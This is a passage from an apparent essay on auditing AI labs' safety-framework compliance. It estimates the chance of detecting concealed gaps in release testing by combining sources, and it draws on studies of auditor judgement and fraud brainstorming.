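The most useful data would come from surprise re-examinations of past releases. A regulator or independent body would randomly choose releases that had already had an ordinary review, and a new team with much better access would examine them again. The releases should predate the program's announcement, because a lab can't go back and comply. For the same reason, Dyck and colleagues counted only misconduct that began before Andersen's collapse. A lab could still destroy or alter records unless an outsider already held copies or hashes of them.

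Suppose the new team re-examines 100 release decisions across several labs, including internal deployments and model updates. It finds ten departures, three of which the ordinary reviews had also found. Ordinary reviews would then appear to catch about 30% of departures, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% to 65%. With 40 departures, 12 of which the ordinary reviews had found, the interval would narrow to 17% to 47%. Finding 40 departures at the same rate would mean re-examining about 400 decisions, which would take several years. If the new team also missed some departures, the true detection rate would be lower than estimated.

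A cheaper way to estimate how many departures go undetected is to have two teams review the same releases independently. If one team finds eight departures, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists, then the first team caught four of the second team's six. That suggests the first team catches about two-thirds of all departures, so its eight would be two-thirds of a total of about 12. Together the teams found ten different departures, so they probably missed about two. This estimate is too low if some departures are hidden too well for either team to find, which is likely when concealment is deliberate.

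Feinstein's approach would need many reviews by different reviewers, with the reports that found no problems published alongside the others. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could supply some of these reviews. But because labs will choose their own auditors, it would be hard to separate differences between auditors from differences between labs unless someone assigned the auditors at random.

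Labs could provide figures like those in Soltes's study much sooner. Each lab could tell a regulator how many breaches of its framework it had confirmed internally that year, using a common definition. The regulator could then compare the total with the number the public knew about. Anthropic's board already receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches, so at least one lab should have most of the information. A low count would be hard to interpret, though, because a lab that rarely investigates will confirm few breaches.

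## How likely is a review using several sources to find a concealed gap?

Nobody can measure how often reviews of AI labs catch concealed deviations until someone re-examines past releases on a large scale. A reviewer can still make a rough estimate by asking how likely each source is to expose a gap and whether the sources would miss the same gaps. Using several sources in a review is a form of triangulation, which means testing one claim against sources that are unlikely to be wrong or falsified together.

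### Checking one claim

Suppose the invented lab's system card states, "We ran the biological-risk evaluation on the final model before release." This is true only if someone ran all the tests the framework calls for, the tested model was the one released, and the results came in before the launch. No single record covers all three conditions. A job log can show that a test ran on the right file but not which questions the model answered. The raw outputs contain the questions and answers, but the answers might come from an earlier checkpoint.

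The reviewer should write down what each source ought to contain before opening any of them. Otherwise they can easily look at whatever turns up and decide that it fits. In the table, the contractor is an outside firm that grades the model's answers by hand.

| Source | What it should contain if the claim is true | A mismatch that matters | A mismatch that probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | A test job that loaded the final checkpoint and finished before release | No test job after training ended | Times one hour apart because of a clock change |
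| Raw outputs | Answers to every question, produced during that job, with scores that match the system card | The hash of an earlier checkpoint, or 400 answers to 500 questions | A few blank answers that the team reran |
| Contractor's invoice | Grading work between the end of training and the release | Grading only in early March | An April invoice for work done in March |
| Release record | The hash of the tested file, and an approval dated after the results | A different hash, or an approval that predates the results | A misspelled model name beside the right hash |
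| Separate staff accounts | An engineer and an approver who describe the same test run without prompting | A run that only one of them has heard of | Dates that differ by a day or two |

At the invented lab, the final checkpoint and the release both date from March 24. The tests could run in a few minutes that day, but people grading the answers would need longer. If the contractor's invoice covers only March 4 to 8, its graders can't have seen answers from the released model. The lab might reply that it graded the final answers with software. In that case there should be a record of a grading job on March 24, and the reviewer can ask for it.

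Agreement between two sources adds little if one copied the other. The release record may contain the line "biological evaluation complete" only because a form imported it from the testing team's summary. The two documents are then a single piece of evidence, as were Wirecard's books and the trustee's letters that its accountants copied into them.

### Combining the chances

Assume that the head of testing has hidden the missing test, and that each source has this chance of exposing it:

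- altered records, 12%
- interviews, 15%
- system logs, 30%
- a report from an insider, 30%

All four figures are assumptions. The 12% is roughly the chance that sampling 40 of 200 release decisions catches at least one of three altered ones. The figure for insiders would be right if seven people knew about the gap and each had a 5% chance of reporting it. The other two are guesses.

If the sources are independent, the chance that all of them miss the gap is

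0.88 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.37

The review then has about a 63% chance of finding it, more than twice the chance from the best single source.

Sources are independent if the failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail. Independence is doubtful when people are hiding something, because someone who rewrites an approval memo may also coach the engineers and ask a friend on the infrastructure team to rename a job.

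Suppose that in half of all cases the people involved coordinate so well that the records, interviews and logs reveal nothing. Only the insider's 30% is left in those cases, while the original figures still hold in the rest:

0.5 × 63% + 0.5 × 30% ≈ 47%

About a third of the fall from 63% to 47% comes from the internal sources failing together. If they failed together in half of all cases but each still exposed the gap as often overall as it did originally, the review would have a 58% chance of finding it. The rest of the fall comes from each internal source working less often. The logs, for example, now expose the gap in 15% of cases overall instead of 30%.

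The 47% also assumes that coordination doesn't affect the insider. If the same people can keep every potential insider quiet too, the chance falls to 32%.

### Adding a fifth source

Suppose the reviewer has time for one more source, with a 20% chance of exposing the gap. If the people who control the other records also control the committee's minutes, the minutes would reveal nothing in the coordinated cases, and adding them would raise the overall chance only from 47% to 50%. An invoice that the reviewer gets directly from the contractor would be a better choice, because it could still expose the gap in those cases and would raise the overall chance to 57%.

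More internal records could raise the review's overall chance of finding a concealed gap to 65% at most. Even if the records exposed every uncoordinated gap, the review would still depend on an insider in the other half of cases.

Two teams with different managers aren't necessarily separate sources, because the same executive may be able to tell both to change their records.

Reviewers can depend on each other too. Brundage and colleagues call for verification by several teams with "no shared dependencies" at the highest of their four assurance levels. Two teams that get all their files from the same coordinator at the lab wouldn't meet that standard. Each team can also be tempted to leave work to the other. *Audit evidence, technology, and judgement* (Barr-Pulliam, Calvin and colleagues, 2023), a review of 58 articles, describes a theoretical model in which this problem makes the evidence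 less precise when a large and a small accounting firm audit a company together.

### What a clean report is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean report should change someone's opinion. Let p be the probability, before the review, that a deviation exists, and d the detection probability. A lab with a deviation gets a clean report with probability 1 − d. If a lab without one always gets a clean report, the probability that a deviation exists despite the clean report is

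p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If 30 of 100 releases have a hidden deviation, a review with a 47% chance of detecting each one would find about 14. The other 86 releases would get clean reports, including 16 with a deviation that the review missed. A release with a clean report would therefore have a 16/86, or about 19%, chance of having a hidden deviation.

| Chance of a deviation before the review | After a clean report, if detection is 12% | If detection is 47% | If detection is 63% |
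|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| 30% | 27% | 19% | 14% |
| 50% | 47% | 35% | 27% |
| 70% | 67% | 55% | 46% |

If a review detects only 12% of deviations, a clean report should barely reduce a reader's suspicion. Even at 63% detection, a substantial risk remains unless the reader already trusted the lab. A review would have to detect about 88% of deviations for a clean report to lower the reader's estimated probability of a concealed deviation from 30% to 5%.

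Readers can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same clean report. If the review had a 47% chance of detecting a deviation, a reader who initially put the probability of one at 10% should lower it to 6%, while a reader who started at 70% should still think a deviation is more likely than not. Both should give the report the same weight, though, by multiplying their odds of a deviation by 1 − d, or 0.53, where d is the chance of detection.

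A clean report also makes it more likely that any remaining deviation involves coordinated concealment. In the example, people coordinate the concealment in half of the deviant cases, but in about two-thirds of the cases that the review misses. Repeating the same review would therefore have less than its original 47% chance of finding a deviation. A follow-up should concentrate on former employees, suppliers and other sources that the lab's managers can't influence.

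### When honest records disagree

Records at an honest lab sometimes conflict. A clock may be wrong, an engineer may misremember a date, or an employee may report a skipped test without knowing that another team ran it. If each of the four sources wrongly suggests a gap 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

Among the same 100 releases, the review would find a real gap in 14 of the 30 deviant ones and raise a false alarm in about 13 of the 70 honest ones. A reviewer who treated every mismatch as proof would accuse almost as many honest teams as dishonest ones.

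Requiring two sources to point to a gap would cut the false alarm rate to about 1.4%. But it would cut the detection rate from 47% to about 10%, because in the coordinated cases only the insider can expose anything. It is better to investigate every serious mismatch, even if it comes from one source, and to set a high standard for what goes in the report.

A mismatch shows that something is wrong with the evidence but not which source is at fault. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces a passage from the auditing standard ISA 500 that makes this point, with the example of managers and internal auditors who answer inquiries inconsistently. A fair procedure for finding out could go like this:

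1. Copy the conflicting records before asking anyone about them, and rule out the reviewer's own mistakes, such as opening the wrong file.
2. List the innocent explanations and the record that each would have left.
3. Interview the people involved before telling them about the conflict. Then give the lab the details and a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, to reply in writing.
4. Check the reply against a record that its author couldn't have edited.
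5. Ask a reviewer who didn't find the mismatch to classify it as explained, a confirmed departure, or unresolved. Calling a departure concealed requires further evidence that someone hid it.
6. Publish the lab's reply beside the finding, without any secrets, and send remaining disputes to an arbitrator.

The right of reply and the arbitrator follow recommendations by Brundage and colleagues, who want companies to be able to correct factual errors and add context at set points in an audit, but not to influence its conclusions or delay it.

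The lab shouldn't have to prove its innocence with records it had no reason to keep. A missing invoice means nothing if the lab never hired a contractor. But if the lab's own rules required a signed test report and nobody can find one, the reviewer should report that it is missing.

### How well do auditors combine evidence?

The calculations also assume that a reviewer notices conflicts between sources and gives them proper weight. In *Assessing Fraud Risk, Trustworthiness, Reliability, and Truthfulness* (2010), a Virginia Tech dissertation, 64 experienced auditors examined a fictitious company whose finance managers tried to deceive them in some versions of the case and were honest in others. After reading the audit files and the managers' answers, the auditors could not tell the deceptive versions from the honest ones.

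The auditors then received evidence from operating staff outside the finance department. They raised their estimates of fraud risk when this evidence contradicted dishonest managers, and lowered them when it supported honest ones. The second source let the auditors correct a mistake that they could not correct from the managers' answers alone. But the experimenters gave them this evidence, while a reviewer at a lab has to look for it.

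Auditors surveyed for *Auditor Use of Benchmarks to Assess Fraud Risk* relied heavily on the client's figures from the previous year and on other numbers in its accounts, but comparisons with industry data, cash flows and nonfinancial measures were better at flagging fraud. The best indicator was the difference between a company's revenue growth and its industry's. In *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009) matched companies charged with revenue fraud to competitors. The companies charged were more likely than their competitors to report revenue growth out of line with the growth in their physical capacity, such as warehouse space or the number of shops.

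Auditors can weigh good evidence badly. In *When Is the Averaging Effect Present in Auditor Judgments?*, Lambert and Peytcheva (2020) gave experienced auditors either one strong piece of bad news about a company or the same piece with a weaker one. The auditors judged the company more harshly when they saw the strong piece alone, as if they had averaged the two. If a strong warning deserves an 8 out of 10 and a weak one a 4, averaging gives 6, although the two together should cause at least as much concern as the strong one.

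The averaging effect was smaller when the evidence contradicted the auditors' first impression of the company. So if a reviewer of an AI lab finds that the tested files differ from the released ones, they should report this separately from minor discrepancies in dates.

Irrelevant evidence can also weaken a judgment, which gives a lab with something to hide a reason to send reviewers many harmless files. Eilifsen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the dilution effect in auditors judgments using a frequency response mode*, found that this effect was smaller when auditors expressed risk as a frequency (30 in 100 companies) instead of a probability (30%).

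The order of the evidence also matters. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues describe an experiment in which 63 Australian auditors saw evidence about a client's business that contradicted its financial statements. The auditors rated the risk of a serious misstatement higher when they saw the contradictory evidence last. Requiring them to justify their ratings in writing reduced the effect.

Auditors also tend to explain away evidence that contradicts management. In *Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Estimate Assumptions*, Austin, Hammersley and Ricci (2019) asked some auditors to document only the evidence that supported their preliminary conclusion, and others to document evidence on both sides. The second group was less dismissive of contradictory evidence and made better judgments about a biased estimate. Reviewers of AI labs could also document evidence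 on both sides, with little extra work.

If the reviewer in the earlier example accepts a false explanation for one in four of the real gaps that the sources expose, the chance of detection falls from 47% to 35%. If the chance of a deviation was 30% before the review, a clean report then lowers it to 22% instead of 19%.

When different people test different records, someone also has to combine their findings. Hammersley, Leiby and Nielsen (2026), in *Improving Auditors' Review of Inconsistent Audit Evidence*, studied people who check other auditors' work. Reviewers whose mindset encouraged them to consider the evidence as a whole found more inconsistencies than those who concentrated on avoiding mistakes, and were more likely to tell the manager in charge.

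### Brainstorming about fraud

American auditing standards require audit teams to discuss how the client might commit fraud. Reviewers at an AI lab could similarly ask how they would hide a skipped test if they ran the testing team, and which records they would forget to change.

*Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment* reports an experiment in which teams ended up with fewer ideas overall than their members had produced alone, but more good ones. Some of the good ideas came up only during the meeting. The teams also rated the risk of fraud higher afterwards.

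Brazel, Carpenter and Jenkins (2010), in *Auditors' Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud*, surveyed auditors about their brainstorming meetings about fraud in 179 audits. In audits with better meetings, the tests that auditors ran were more closely tied to the risks they had identified. But even a well-run meeting brought no benefit if the team's leader arrived with well-known preconceptions, according to NC State (2010). The most junior reviewer should therefore probably speak first.

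*An Audit Partner-Led Field Intervention in Fraud Brainstorming*, a field experiment, found that guidance for the partners who ran these meetings was associated with more skepticism and more identified fraud risks. All three studies measured ideas, risk ratings or planned tests, so they don't show that brainstorming helps auditors catch more fraud.

Another field experiment from 2010, which compared three ways of brainstorming, should no longer count as evidence. The journal retracted it after its authors, citing a confidentiality agreement, failed to produce the raw data. According to Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, investigators later found that one author, James Hunton, had fabricated data in dozens of studies.

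### The cost of chasing a false alarm

A reviewer who investigates a mismatch and finds an innocent explanation has done the job properly, but may be penalized for it. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked 89 experienced auditors to rate an imaginary junior colleague, Sam. Sam had noticed that a division's revenue grew by 7% while its workforce and production space shrank by about 20%, and had gone over budget to investigate.

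On a scale from −5 to +5, Sam's average score was 3.26 when the extra work uncovered a misstatement and 1.65 when it didn't, even though the decision to investigate was equally sensible in both cases. Explaining in the budget file why the extra work was done made no significant difference.

Occasional rewards don't solve this. In an experiment with 112 auditors, those who learned they had been rewarded for a justified but fruitless investigation were less likely to act on the next warning sign, according to NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021). They apparently felt lucky and didn't want to risk another fruitless investigation. Accounting students did investigate more when they learned that their supervisor consistently supported such work.

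An organization that reviews AI labs could set aside time for false alarms before the review starts. In the example with 100 releases, nearly half of the flagged cases would be honest, so a manager who expected every investigation to find a concealed gap would soon discourage staff from looking.

### Are the figures too precise?

One objection to this calculation is that 47% looks like a measurement, although every number used to calculate it is an assumption. A lab could also choose favorable assumptions and advertise the result.

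The 47% detection rate is very uncertain. If each source's chance of success is half the assumed figure and coordination is as common as assumed, the review detects 26% of hidden gaps. If each chance is twice the assumed figure, it detects 76%. If the chance of a deviation was 30% before the review, a clean report lowers it to 24% in the first case and 9% in the second. The 30% is a guess too. One possible comparison is the estimate that about one in ten large American companies commits securities fraud in a given year, but that is a different kind of misconduct.

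The simple formula also treats each source separately. In practice, an odd job name that proves nothing by itself may help the reviewer decide whom to interview, and the interview may lead to a deleted file. Building up evidence this way could raise the chance of detection above the formula's figure, even above 63%.

A reviewer who gives no numbers and writes only that a clean report provides "reasonable assurance" is still making assumptions about how well the sources work and how likely they are to fail together, but readers can't see or dispute them. It would be more honest to choose the assumptions before the review begins and publish them with the resulting range.

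Comparisons between review plans are more reliable than the percentages. If there is any chance that insiders coordinate, adding an outside record improves the review more than adding an equally informative record they control. A reviewer can therefore choose the next source without knowing whether the true detection rate is 26% or 76%.
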